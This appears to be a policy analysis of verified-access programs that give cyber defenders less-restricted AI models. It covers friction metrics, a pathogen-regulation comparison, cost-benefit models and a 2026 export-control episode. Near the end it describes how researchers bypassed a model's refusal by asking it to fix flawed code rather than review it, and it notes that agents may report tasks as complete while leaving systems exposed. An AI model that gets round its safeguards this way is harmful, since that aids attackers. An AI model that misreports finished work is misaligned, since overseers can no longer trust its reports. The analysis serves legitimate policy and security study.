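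One solution would be for the developer and the client to agree in advance on an independent reviewer. The reviewer could sign the client's confidentiality agreement, read only the flagged conversations and tell the developer whether the work was authorized. Clients would have to trust one more person with their secrets, but they could choose someone who already handles confidential security work.

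Small operators may gain little from either remedy. A regulated company that adopts Anthropic's system has to staff the alert queue itself, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A large bank already has people who investigate alerts around the clock. A hospital with one IT manager would have to set up the storage, manage the encryption keys and check whether each alert was real. If the hospital has the right healthcare agreement, it may be better off with standard retention, where Anthropic stores the data and has its own reviewers.

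## How to measure friction

An AI developer can count the people who apply for verified access, but friction may most affect defenders who never apply. A malware analyst who reads the ID requirements and closes the page doesn't appear in the application records.

Suppose 1,000 defenders are eligible for a program, and some of them drop out at each stage:

| Stage | Share who get through | Defenders remaining | Defenders lost |
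|---|---|---|---|
| Start an application | 60% | 600 | 400 |
| Finish it | 70% | 420 | 180 |
| Get approved | 90% | 378 | 42 |
| Get access that works | 80% | 302 | 76 |

The developer approves 90% of the eligible defenders who finish, but coverage is 30% (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8). Reviewers rejected 42 of the 698 defenders who end up without access. Halving these mistaken rejections would give about 17 more people working access. If 800 defenders started instead of 600, about 100 more would get working access, or somewhat fewer if the newcomers are less likely to finish.

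In practice the developer wouldn't even see the 90%, because some applicants aren't eligible. If 80 ineligible people also finished and reviewers approved two of them, the developer would record 380 approvals out of 500, or 76%. If those 80 stopped applying, the approval rate would rise to 90% without any change for defenders.

The approval rate can also rise while coverage falls. Suppose the developer adds several pages to the form, and now only 50% of eligible defenders start it and 60% of those finish. Those who finish are the best prepared, so reviewers approve 95% of them. If 80% of those approved still get working access, coverage drops to 23%.

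### Five measures

The time to first useful answer runs from when a model first refuses work that the program covers until it first completes such work. This is longer than the review because it also includes finding the right administrator, gathering evidence and switching the access on.

The calculation has to include defenders who are still waiting. Suppose ten defenders run into refusals. Two get a useful answer on day 2, two on day 5 and one on day 14. Of the other five, two have been waiting for 6 days and three for 20. The median for the five who have an answer is 5 days, but that figure leaves out the five who are still waiting.

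A standard correction, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, looks at each day on which someone got an answer and asks what share of the people still waiting did not. On day 2, that was eight out of ten. On day 5, it was six out of eight. Only four people had waited until day 14 without an answer, and three of them are still waiting. The estimated share without an answer after day 14 is therefore

8/10 × 6/8 × 3/4 = 45%

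The share still waiting first falls below half on day 14, so the median wait is 14 days, almost three times the first figure. The calculation should include defenders who give up and count them as never having received an answer. Otherwise, a developer could lower its median by causing the applicants with the longest waits to give up.

Abandonment is easiest to act on when the developer measures it separately for each step. The rate is the share of people who reach a step but don't complete it within, say, 30 days. The developer should count technical failures separately, since someone whose photo won't upload hasn't decided to leave. It should also link repeated attempts by the same person, or one defender who tries five times could count as five abandonments. Some of the people who leave will be attackers, which means the checks are working. To estimate how many were defenders, the developer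 could contact a random sample of those who left and look for public evidence of their work, such as a credit in the CVE list.

The wrongful rejection rate is the number of eligible applicants the developer rejects, divided by all eligible applicants who get a decision. Anthropic once told applicants to expect such mistakes "occasionally", but a developer can estimate the rate by auditing its decisions. Suppose it has approved 3,800 eligible applicants and rejected 1,000 applications. It gives 100 randomly chosen rejections to experienced reviewers, who find that 20 came from eligible defenders. If the same share holds for all 1,000 rejections, about 200 were mistakes, and the rate is 200 / (3,800 + 200), or 5%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 7%.

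Counting successful appeals would be easier, but many people don't appeal, so this method would undercount mistakes. When OpenAI ruled out appeals in August, the count would have been zero.

The rate of refusals after approval is the share of requests that a defender's tier allows but the model or its filters still refuse. Cisco Talos advises security teams to start by auditing their own refusal rates. It calls the burden of blocked defensive work the "safety penalty" and considers the refusal rate the most direct measure of it, since every refusal returns an analyst to manual work. A team that knows its rate can decide whether it needs a fallback model.

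A refusal rate is more useful when the team converts it into hours. If a team sends 2,000 requests a month, the model refuses 3% of them, and each refusal means 20 minutes of manual work, the team loses 20 hours a month. Ten refusals in the middle of an intrusion could do more harm than all 60 refusals in an ordinary month, so the team should track emergencies separately.

The rate can also fall because people stop asking for things the model refuses. A fixed set of test requests avoids this problem, and Campbell and colleagues used one. They want developers to report false refusals alongside the usual tests of whether a model helps attackers. An approved team could run a similar set every month, sending each request several times because the answers vary.

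Teams that rely on AI agents should inspect a sample of finished jobs as well as counting error messages. A person notices a refusal and can rephrase the request, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently, reporting the task complete while leaving a system exposed.

### Coverage by head and by protection

Coverage by head treats Microsoft and a volunteer maintainer as equals. Weighted coverage gives each defender a weight, w, for the protection that access would let them provide:

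weighted coverage = (sum of w for defenders with access) / (sum of w for all eligible defenders)

One possible weight is the number of additional flaws a defender would fix. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, warn against counting every suspected flaw a model reports, because many reports are wrong and someone has to check them. They calculate the cost of each fix that the software's maintainer accepts:

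cost per accepted fix = (G + V + R + T) / (N × π)

G is the cost of generating the reports, V is the cost of checking them, R is the cost of preparing fixes, and T is the cost of the maintainer's review and release. N is the number of reports, and π is the share that describe real flaws.

Staff time can limit the number of fixes even when the model is cheap. Suppose one report in ten is genuine, checking a report takes an hour, and preparing and releasing a fix takes five. Each fix then takes 15 hours, including ten spent checking reports. A vendor with 1,500 staff hours a year can complete 100 fixes a year, while an organization with 7.5 hours a year can complete one every two years.

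Now suppose the 1,000 eligible defenders are 10 such vendors and 990 such small organizations. All the vendors have access, along with 292 of the small organizations. Coverage by head is still 30%, but weighted coverage is much higher:

(10 × 100 + 292 × 0.5) / (10 × 100 + 990 × 0.5) = 1,146 / 1,495 ≈ 77%

This weighting favors programs that start with large vendors, as Project Glasswing did. It gives no weight to a hospital that uses a model to investigate break-ins but never writes a patch. Weighting by the number of people who depend on each organization would count the hospital for more, but it would ignore how much the hospital could do with the model. No single weight is right for every kind of defender, so it is safer to also publish the unweighted share of defenders covered within each group, such as hospitals or open-source maintainers.

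### What is already public

The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have published on each measure, and how outsiders could fill the gaps.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first useful answer | Review targets, but no results | No target | Ask applicants to keep a diary of dates |
| Abandonment by step | Nothing | Nothing | Follow a group of defenders from the first page of the form |
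| Wrongful rejection | An admission that it happens | No rate | Ask defenders with strong public records to apply |
| Refusals after approval | A warning, and tests on offensive tasks | A warning, and tests on offensive requests | Run a fixed set of defensive requests from an approved account |
| Coverage | The approximate size of Project Glasswing | Round membership figures | Survey defenders chosen without regard to whether they applied |

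Membership figures are hard to compare even within one program. In May, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had expanded access to thousands of individuals and organizations. That figure combines the two, while OpenAI counted them separately in September, so comparing the numbers doesn't show how fast the program grew over the summer.

Anthropic publishes much more about the flaws its models find than about its application process. *About this dashboard* explains changes to the company's regularly updated figures on vulnerability reports. Three totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, fell from October to November because Anthropic had discovered that many findings were duplicates. Anthropic could publish and correct figures on its application process in the same way.

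To estimate coverage, an outsider needs a list of defenders that doesn't come from the developer. Mosk's list of people and teams credited with finding a flaw in 2024 is a good starting point for independent researchers. The outsider could draw 400 names at random and ask whether they had heard of the programs, applied, and got working access. The list leaves out incident responders and malware analysts, who rarely get such credit, and anyone who entered the field after 2024.

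Many of the 400 people invited wouldn't answer. Suppose 200 do, and 120 of them never applied. That is 60% of those who answered, but the true share among the 400 could be as low as 30% if everyone who didn't answer had applied, or as high as 80% if none of them had. Paying people to respond or phoning some of those who didn't would narrow this range, but doubling the number of invitations wouldn't.

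### Finding what drives defenders away

The measures show where defenders drop out, but not why. If half the applicants leave before the identity check, they may not want to show a passport, or they may not want to buy a hardware key first.

A rule change that applies to only some defenders can help separate these explanations. For example, OpenAI's hardware key requirement took effect for individuals on 1 September, according to Yubico. Organizations can serve as a comparison group because they could instead attest that their sign-in systems resisted phishing.

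Suppose the number of individuals who finish an application falls from 1,000 in August to 700 in September, while the number of organizations falls from 500 to 450. If the number of individuals would otherwise have fallen by the same 10%, 900 would have finished. The key requirement then prevented 200 applications, or 22% of the expected 900.

This estimate is wrong because something else affected individuals at the same time. Individual Daybreak Blue users began losing access on 19 August because of OpenAI's verification error, and the angry forum threads that followed may have put others off. Some people may also have rushed to apply in August to avoid the new rule, which would exaggerate the fall in September.

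Yubico began selling its discounted keys in ten more countries on the day the requirement took effect. Comparing those countries with countries without the discount could show how much the price of a key matters. The comparison would be misleading if Yubico chose those ten because demand there was already growing.

Anthropic also changed its data retention rule. According to its *Cyber Use Case* application form in April, organizations with zero data retention weren't eligible. By October, Anthropic was accepting those with a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. If applications from organizations with zero retention rose much faster than those from others, the old rule had probably kept many of them out. But Anthropic also introduced its new tiers and added Mythos models in October, and these changes may have appealed most to the large companies that tend to have zero retention.

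The next opportunity to measure friction comes on 15 December, when Defense Access stops accepting API keys. Anthropic already requires organizations in the two higher tiers to turn off their keys, so they can serve as a comparison group, although they are probably larger and better staffed. Anthropic could get a more reliable estimate by giving a randomly chosen half of its Defense Access members until mid-January to stop using keys, but those accounts would have weaker protection for one more month.

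Randomly offering help with applications would reveal more about small operators. Suppose a researcher randomly divides 1,500 water utilities into three groups of 500. The first group hears nothing, the second gets a letter about the program, and the third gets the letter and an offer to have a specialist handle the application. Six months later, 2% of the first group has working access, compared with 5% of the second and 14% of the third. The letter added 3 percentage points, so some utilities hadn't known about the program. The specialist added another 9, which suggests the work of applying was a bigger obstacle.

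The researcher has to compare all the utilities that were offered help with all those that weren't, because utilities that accept help are probably more motivated than the rest. If 30% of the third group accepted, a 9-point difference in access between the groups would mean the specialist raised access by about 30 points among those that accepted (9 / 0.30). The main threat is that help spreads between groups, which would make the offer look less effective than it was. For example, two neighboring utilities may share an IT provider that learns how to apply for one and then applies for the other. Assigning whole regions to each group would reduce this problem, but the researcher would need more utilities to get an equally precise estimate.

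Existing subsidies could provide a similar test at little extra cost. In August, Anthropic announced a Defender Advantage Fund with $35 million in Claude credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. It planned to start with a few pilot grants to learn what works. If more organizations qualify than the fund can support, Anthropic could draw lots among them and compare the winners with the losers. If it gives the credits to the most promising applicants instead, it won't know whether they succeeded because of them.

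Researchers can survey non-applicants about why they didn't apply, but people don't always know their own reasons. An engineer who never got around to applying may say that ID checks invade privacy, because that sounds better. Asking people about the last task a model refused, and what they did next, should produce more reliable answers than asking their opinion of the program.

A choice experiment can put a price on a particular requirement. The researcher shows defenders pairs of imaginary programs that differ in price, identity checks and data retention, and asks which they would join. Suppose the choices fit this score for each program:

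score = −0.02 × (monthly price in dollars) − 1.2 × (ID check) − 0.8 × (data retention)

The last two terms are 1 if the program has the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. An ID check lowers the score as much as a $60 increase in the monthly price (1.2 / 0.02), and data retention as much as a $40 increase. The chance that someone prefers program A to program B is

1 / (1 + e^(score B − score A))

If A costs $40 and requires an ID while B costs $100 and requires no ID, both score −2, and defenders split evenly. Cutting A's price to $20 would raise its share to about 60%.

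Survey participants choose between hypothetical safeguards, so their answers may overstate how much they object to real ones. Someone who says they would need $60 a month to accept an ID check might show an ID without complaint when a server is under attack. Researchers can test this by making some choices real, for example by offering approved defenders a discount for accepting data retention on work that would otherwise be exempt.

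### What happened to pathogen research

The US government has long had to keep dangerous pathogens away from terrorists without stopping legitimate research on them. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores that infected 22 people and killed five. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes how Congress responded by tightening its rules on select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that could serve as weapons. The USA PATRIOT Act barred several groups from possessing them, including people with serious criminal convictions and most visitors from countries the government considered sponsors of terrorism. A 2002 law required laboratories to register and to submit names and identifying information, such as fingerprints, for everyone who needed access.

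These rules combine eligibility bars with friction, much as verified access programs do. In 2010, Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of their effect on research. They compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, leaving out review articles and other papers that the rules wouldn't affect. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that wasn't on the list. They then matched the papers with research funding, and Morse reports the results:

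| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper after 2002, as a multiple of the earlier cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

The study concluded that select agent research had become two to five times as expensive. That range roughly matches the raw figures for anthrax and Ebola, but *Klebsiella* research also became more expensive. Dividing by the increase for *Klebsiella* leaves a factor of 3.7 for anthrax and only 1.5 for Ebola.

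Even these smaller numbers may include costs that the rules didn't cause. Morse points out that the study didn't account for the kind of research being done, or for the rising cost of animals and of animal studies in high-security laboratories. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Funding also grew after the attacks, and new money often pays for buildings and equipment long before it leads to papers. Morse helped lead the committee that designed the original select agent rules and worked for the agency that enforced them, but that doesn't make these objections less valid.

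Interviews help explain where some of the money went. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that scientists told researchers they had paid for guards, walls and security cameras out of research funds. Some said the paperwork doubled the time their work took. They had to record exact sample volumes even when moving material between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said clearance for the highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998, but by 2010 it took six to nine months to get into even the lower-security laboratory where people trained for it. The Army had added its own rules to the federal ones, so the laws account for only part of that delay.

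Some of the predicted damage didn't occur. The number of papers rose, and American scientists didn't leave the field en masse, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010). A few large institutions didn't take over the research, either. New scientists entered the field, though many soon left, which didn't happen with *Klebsiella*. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola.

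Scientists who complained about the costs of the select agent rules may still have supported them. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research money for required security upgrades. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that select agents should be regulated, and they considered the background check the most effective part of the rules. A survey of cyber defenders should likewise ask which checks they would keep.

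The most useful lesson for an AI developer is that a field can grow while each piece of work becomes much more expensive. Someone who counted only papers or scientists would have concluded that the rules were harmless. Similarly, the "thousands" of Daybreak members could include many who spend hours each month on access settings and blocked requests. A researcher could check this by tracking accepted fixes per staff hour and using work that needs no verification, such as ordinary code review, as the control.

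The comparison with pathogen research is limited because defenders have easier alternatives. An American scientist who wanted to study live anthrax had to follow the rules or choose another subject, so much of the burden showed up as higher costs. A defender can download an open-weight model the same afternoon instead of applying for verified access. Friction is therefore more likely to keep defenders from applying, which makes surveys of non-applicants more important than they were in the pathogen study.

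### Figures a program could publish

A developer could publish a short set of figures every three months, separately for individuals and organizations in each tier:

- the number of applications started, finished and approved, and the number of approved applicants who have used their access
- the median time to first useful answer, and the time within which 90% of applicants get one, including people who are still waiting or have given up
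- the wrongful rejection rate from a random audit
- the refusal rate after approval on a fixed set of permitted tasks
- the number of organizations with working access in each sector, such as water or healthcare

These figures would help attackers very little. When most applicants are honest, an overall approval rate doesn't show an impostor how likely a false identity is to pass. Approval rates for each kind of evidence would be riskier to publish. If firms that submitted a client reference passed far more often than firms that submitted a CVE credit, an impostor would know to forge a reference. Refusal rates for each type of request could show attackers where the filters are weakest. The developer should give the detailed results to an outside auditor and publish only the totals.

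Small groups also need protection. If a program reported three approved water utilities in a country with only a handful, a thief could probably guess whose accounts to steal. The developer could merge any group with fewer than 50 members into a larger one.

Developers may worry more about competitors than about attackers, since a developer that published a high abandonment rate would look bad next to a rival that published nothing. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on definitions and a publication date, neither would have to publish first.

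If the developer reported how many American community water systems had working access, anyone could calculate coverage by dividing that count by the total number of these systems in the country.

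## When friction outweighs the protection

A verified access program that reaches only 30% of eligible defenders can still be worth having if its checks prevent enough attacks. One that reaches 80% can do more harm than good if attackers pass the checks easily. It also matters what would replace the program, which critics of friction often leave out. They could be making any of three claims:

- The program does more harm than giving no one access.
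- The program does worse than open release, in which the developer drops the checks and lets anyone use the model without cyber restrictions.
- One added requirement, such as a hardware key, costs more than it prevents.

Proving one of these claims doesn't prove the others. A program could be far better than both alternatives and still require a useless form. Even if open release would be better than the program, the developer shouldn't necessarily release the model openly, because withholding it from everyone might be better still.

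### A break-even model

Let B be the benefit if every eligible defender had access at once, and H the harm attackers would do under open release. Both count only what access adds to the tools people already have. The program achieves a share s of the benefit and prevents a share q of the harm. Giving no one access is worth 0, open release is worth B − H, and the program is worth

sB − (1 − q)H

The program beats open release if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit it gives up:

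qH > (1 − s)B

It beats giving no one access if the benefit it achieves is greater than the harm it lets through:

sB > (1 − q)H

The share s is the weighted coverage described earlier, further reduced by delays, refusals after approval, and the hours that successful applicants spend on paperwork.

Suppose B is 100, H is 150 and q is 0.3. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. If every defender provides the same amount of protection and 30% of them have access, s is 0.3. The program then prevents 45 units of harm but gives up 70 units of benefit, so it does worse than open release.

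Now suppose a few large vendors supply 70% of the protection and all of them have access, along with 30% of everyone else. Then s is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79. The program still prevents 45 units of harm but gives up only 21 units of benefit, so it beats open release.

With these numbers, however, giving no one access would be better than either option, because the program lets through 105 units of harm but achieves only 79 units of benefit. The table shows how the result changes if the checks prevent twice as much harm.

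| Harm prevented (q) | Benefit achieved (s) | Program | Open release | No access | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | −75 | −50 | 0 | No access |
| 30% | 79% | −26 | −50 | 0 | No access |
| 60% | 30% | −30 | −50 | 0 | No access |
| 60% | 79% | +19 | −50 | 0 | Program |

A program that achieves 79% of the benefit has to prevent at least 47% of the harm to beat giving no one access, while one that achieves 30% of the benefit has to prevent at least 80% of the harm. So a developer needs very effective checks to justify a program with low coverage.

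The ranking changes if the model is less dangerous. If H were 50 instead of 150, open release would be worth 50. The program that achieves 79% of the benefit and prevents 30% of the harm would be worth 44, so its checks would no longer be worth the friction.

An added requirement is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit it loses. Suppose independent researchers supply 10% of the protection and 30% of them have access. A hardware key requirement drives away 22% of those with access, which loses 0.66 units of benefit (100 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.22). With a harm H of 150, the requirement must prevent more than 0.44% of the harm to be worthwhile. If independent researchers supplied half of the protection, it would have to prevent more than 2.2%.

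When judging whether to add a check, the developer should count only the harm that its other checks would miss. Suppose an identity check prevents 40% of the harm, and a business check would also prevent 40% by itself. If both stop the same attackers, adding the business check prevents no further harm. If they work independently, it prevents 40% of the remaining 60%, or another 24% of the total. Applicants have to fill in the same forms in both cases.

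### Whether vendors' patches protect everyone

In the example, large vendors supply 70% of the protection. With the same values of B, H and q, the program beats open release as long as they supply more than about 36%. Below that, too much of the protection depends on defenders the program doesn't reach.

A vendor's patch protects a water utility only if the utility installs it. Mosk found that vendors with Mythos Preview fixed flaws as quickly as before, but Mosk couldn't observe whether the vendors' customers installed the fixes. Pesoli and colleagues cite figures from the security firm VulnCheck on 884 flaws for which the first evidence of an attack appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 29% of these flaws by the day they were published. For the rest, the first known attack came later, when the vendor may already have had a patch.

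Uninstalled patches make access less valuable, but they don't necessarily strengthen the case for open release. Suppose customers install only half of the vendors' patches, so the vendors' 70 units of protection become 35. The program now provides 44 units of protection and open release provides 65, but the difference is still 21 because the vendors have access either way. The program does look much worse compared with giving no one access, since it lets through the same 105 units of harm for a smaller benefit.

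Many attacks don't involve a software flaw. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report, which found that attackers got in through a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, stolen or abused credentials in 22% and phishing in 16%. Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, found that attackers used a vulnerability in 33% of the cases where it could identify how they got in. A vendor's patch doesn't stop someone who logs in with a stolen password, so small operators have to do some of the work themselves. But much of that work, such as requiring a second proof of identity, doesn't need a model with loosened safeguards, so it adds to the protection small operators must provide without adding much to B.

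The calculation also overstates the benefit of open release because it assumes that every defender would use the access. Few small operators take up even free scanning, and without the checks, a utility with no security staff would still have nobody to run the model. In the case where protection is spread evenly and the program achieves 30% of the benefit, if open release achieved 60% instead of 100%, the program would give up only 30 units of benefit and prevent 45 units of harm, so it would be the better option. Open release would have to achieve more than 75% to be better. In this comparison, friction matters only when it keeps away defenders who would otherwise use the model.

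### When patching is the bottleneck

Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI has made it easy to produce reports of suspected flaws, so the shortage is now of people to check those reports and to review and ship the fixes.

In their Firefox example, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports in two weeks, 22 of which described real vulnerabilities. If checking each report took between half an hour and two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all of them would cost between $5,600 and $56,000. By comparison, Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs of Mythos Preview that produced several dozen findings. Under these assumed hours and wages, checking reports can easily cost as much as finding vulnerabilities.

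Suppose an open-source project can fix 100 flaws a year and learns of 70. If its maintainers get access and find another 80, they can fix 30 more, and 50 will have to wait. If open release then lets outsiders send another 100 genuine reports, the project will still fix 100 a year. The outsiders may find more serious flaws, which the maintainers could fix first, but handling their reports may also take hours that would have gone into fixes.

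Attackers don't have to wait for anyone to review a patch, so a shortage of maintainers reduces the benefit of wider access more than it reduces the harm. This strengthens the case for checks.

The shortage isn't equally severe everywhere. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, and it credited Mythos with finding 271 for a single version of the browser. It had connected the model to its existing systems for generating tests, removing duplicate reports and tracking fixes. Mosk also found that members fixed flaws as quickly as before, which is evidence against a general bottleneck at large vendors. But for volunteers, a plausible but false report can take up an evening they would have spent on a real one.

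A model can also help with the scarce steps of reproducing a flaw, writing a fix and testing it. Friction that keeps maintainers from using a model for these steps makes the bottleneck worse. A developer that can review only a limited number of applications could therefore prioritize people who can fix software over people who would mainly report flaws to others.

Pesoli and colleagues also give a reason to think H is smaller than it looks. Attackers choose the cheapest reliable way in, and buying a stolen password or tricking an employee is often cheaper than developing an attack on an unknown flaw. A model that makes flaws ten times cheaper to find therefore won't produce ten times as many break-ins.

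### How many attackers the checks stop

Because q is the share of harm prevented, a program can turn away most attackers and still have little effect on harm. Suppose opportunists would cause 100 of the 150 units of harm and organized groups the other 50. If the checks stop 90% of the opportunists' harm and 10% of the organized groups', they prevent 95 units, and q is 0.63. If the organized groups would cause 100 units and the opportunists 50, the same checks prevent only 55 units, and q falls to 0.37.

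Checks work best when they burden attackers much more than defenders, but organized groups usually have the resources to pass them. A developer that reports rejecting 1,000 impostors therefore has not shown that it prevented much harm. It would need to know what those impostors could have done with access, and how many impostors with greater capabilities it approved.

Monitoring after approval can also prevent some of the harm. If the application review stops 40% of the harm and monitoring stops half of the rest, together they stop 70%. Monitoring alone would stop 50%. Dropping the review would therefore reduce protection by 20 percentage points instead of 40, but the program would rely more on stored records, which many defenders don't want to provide.

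### A welfare model of withheld release

The break-even model leaves out time. Commey includes it in a model that compares four ways to release AI that both attackers and defenders can use:

- controlled access, in which the developer hosts the model and decides who can use it
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and the public gets it later
- open weights with default safeguards
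- open weights with minimal restrictions

For each policy, the model adds up the benefits and harms over time, giving less weight to later years. It also subtracts a one-time loss for open weights, because nobody can take them back. Harm increases more than proportionally as attackers gain capability that defenders lack. A verified access program counts as controlled access if the developer never opens the AI model to everyone, and as a defender-first window if it eventually does.

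Whether controlled access or release is better depends partly on how quickly sophisticated attackers can find a substitute. The faster they find one, the less controlled access delays them, and the better release looks. In a simplified version of the model, Commey shows that there can be a single speed below which control is better and above which release is better. But if opportunists would do enough damage with an open model, control is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find a substitute.

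Commey also considers a state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding another one takes nothing away from that state, but it may leave defenders without a tool they need. Control is then justified only if it prevents enough harm by other attackers. The danger from foreign intelligence agencies is therefore a weak argument for checks if those agencies already have what they need.

Commey compared all four policies by choosing baseline assumptions and then varying thirteen of the inputs to make 2,048 combinations. Welfare is on an arbitrary scale where higher is better.

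| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.07 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% |

The share of combinations in which controlled access is best depends heavily on the range of assumptions. It is 7.7% when Commey narrows the ranges and 32.3% when they are wider. It also changes a lot with the amount of opportunistic misuse, from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of that range to 38.2% in the highest. These shares are not probabilities, because nobody knows which combinations are realistic.

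Commey assumes that controlled access reaches defenders at a level of 0.18, relative to 1 for open weights and 0.48 for a defender-first window, which is especially unfavorable to controlled access. The 0.18 is much too low if large vendors supply most of the protection and already have access, but it may be about right if small operators have to protect themselves. The ranking therefore depends on the same question about vendors' patches as the simpler model does.

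In the model's baseline, the default safeguards on open weights prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, but their friction reduces defenders' protective work by 13%. Commey shows that these safeguards can be worth keeping if they deter enough casual misuse, even though sophisticated attackers can remove them. The same reasoning applies to an ID check that a front company could pass.

### How long the lead lasts

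A defender-first window helps only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. Commey gives the chance of this as

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where τ is the length of the window in years, μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. If something takes half a year on average, its rate is 2.

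In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5 per year). Suppose attackers take six months, roughly the time by which open-weight models trail closed ones, and the window also lasts six months. Defenders then have about a 50% chance of finishing first. Keeping the model private forever would raise that chance only to 56%, because attackers would find substitutes anyway, while halving the time defenders need would raise it to 69%.

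This formula can include the wait for approval by starting defenders' work later. A two-week wait lowers the chance from 50% to 45%. The utility administrator who needs 20 weeks for the setup would have only an 11% chance. A long window therefore helps defenders little if they spend most of it applying.

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* describes a "limited window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread, and includes hospitals and water treatment plants among the organizations at risk. If that is right, it is more urgent both to block attackers and to give defenders access. A developer can give defenders access sooner by speeding up reviews without weakening them.

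Commey's model also explains why developers may not choose the level of friction that is best for everyone. A developer may restrict its AI model too much if it earns money from exclusive access and doesn't bear the losses when defensive work is prevented, or too little if it gains from having many users and doesn't bear the losses from attacks they carry out.

### The June 2026 restrictions

For almost three weeks in June 2026, US export controls left defenders without Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, though Mythos 5 went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

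Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, Fortune (2026) reported.

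Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) noted that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including American defenders. Its other models remained available.

The government argued that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Officials had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). A senior official called the controls "a last resort", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.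 Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that those concerns may also have been a motive, though Anthropic said officials hadn't raised Chinese access in their talks with the company.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a bypass that got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, because eight other models produced the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7.

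Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and described the tests in more detail in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the patches, which took several manual steps. Moussouris argued that no one could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic had shared the report with Moussouris and asked for an opinion, but it described the tests specifically enough for Amazon or the government to correct any errors.

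On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published an open letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. In the letter, which SC Media calls "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", the group asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that they took the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. The letter had more than 40 signers that evening, including security leaders from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*. The number soon reached nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

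The signers knew what defenders use models for, but Moussouris wrote that colleagues supporting the letter hadn't read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore better evidence of what defenders lost than of what the bypass could do. Even the loss is hard to judge, because the signers also wrote that Fable's strict guardrails had been a joke among security professionals on launch day, and a model that refuses most security work isn't much of a loss to people who do that work. The Glasswing partners who lost Mythos 5 and the programmers who used Fable to fix ordinary code probably had more reason to complain.

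Fable was unavailable for about 19 days. Defenders lost about 11% of its benefit if that benefit would have been spread evenly over a 180-day lead time, or about 34% if it halved every 30 days from the release. Mosk found that Glasswing members' disclosures had climbed to more than four times their 2025 average by June, but many of the flaws published that month came from earlier work, so the figure doesn't show whether the suspension slowed the members down.

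A short suspension can be reasonable when officials don't yet know how serious a bypass is. Suppose the benefit over the whole lead time is 100 units, the suspension loses 11 of them, and a serious bypass would do 60 units of harm in that time. Suspending the model is then worthwhile if the chance that the bypass is serious exceeds 18%. If the suspension loses 34 units, the chance has to exceed 57%. Anthropic's tests suggest that the actual chance was low, but the company finished them after the government had acted. The government's decision is harder to defend if officials could have run similar tests in a day or two, since comparing Fable with models that were already public would have shown how much the bypass added.

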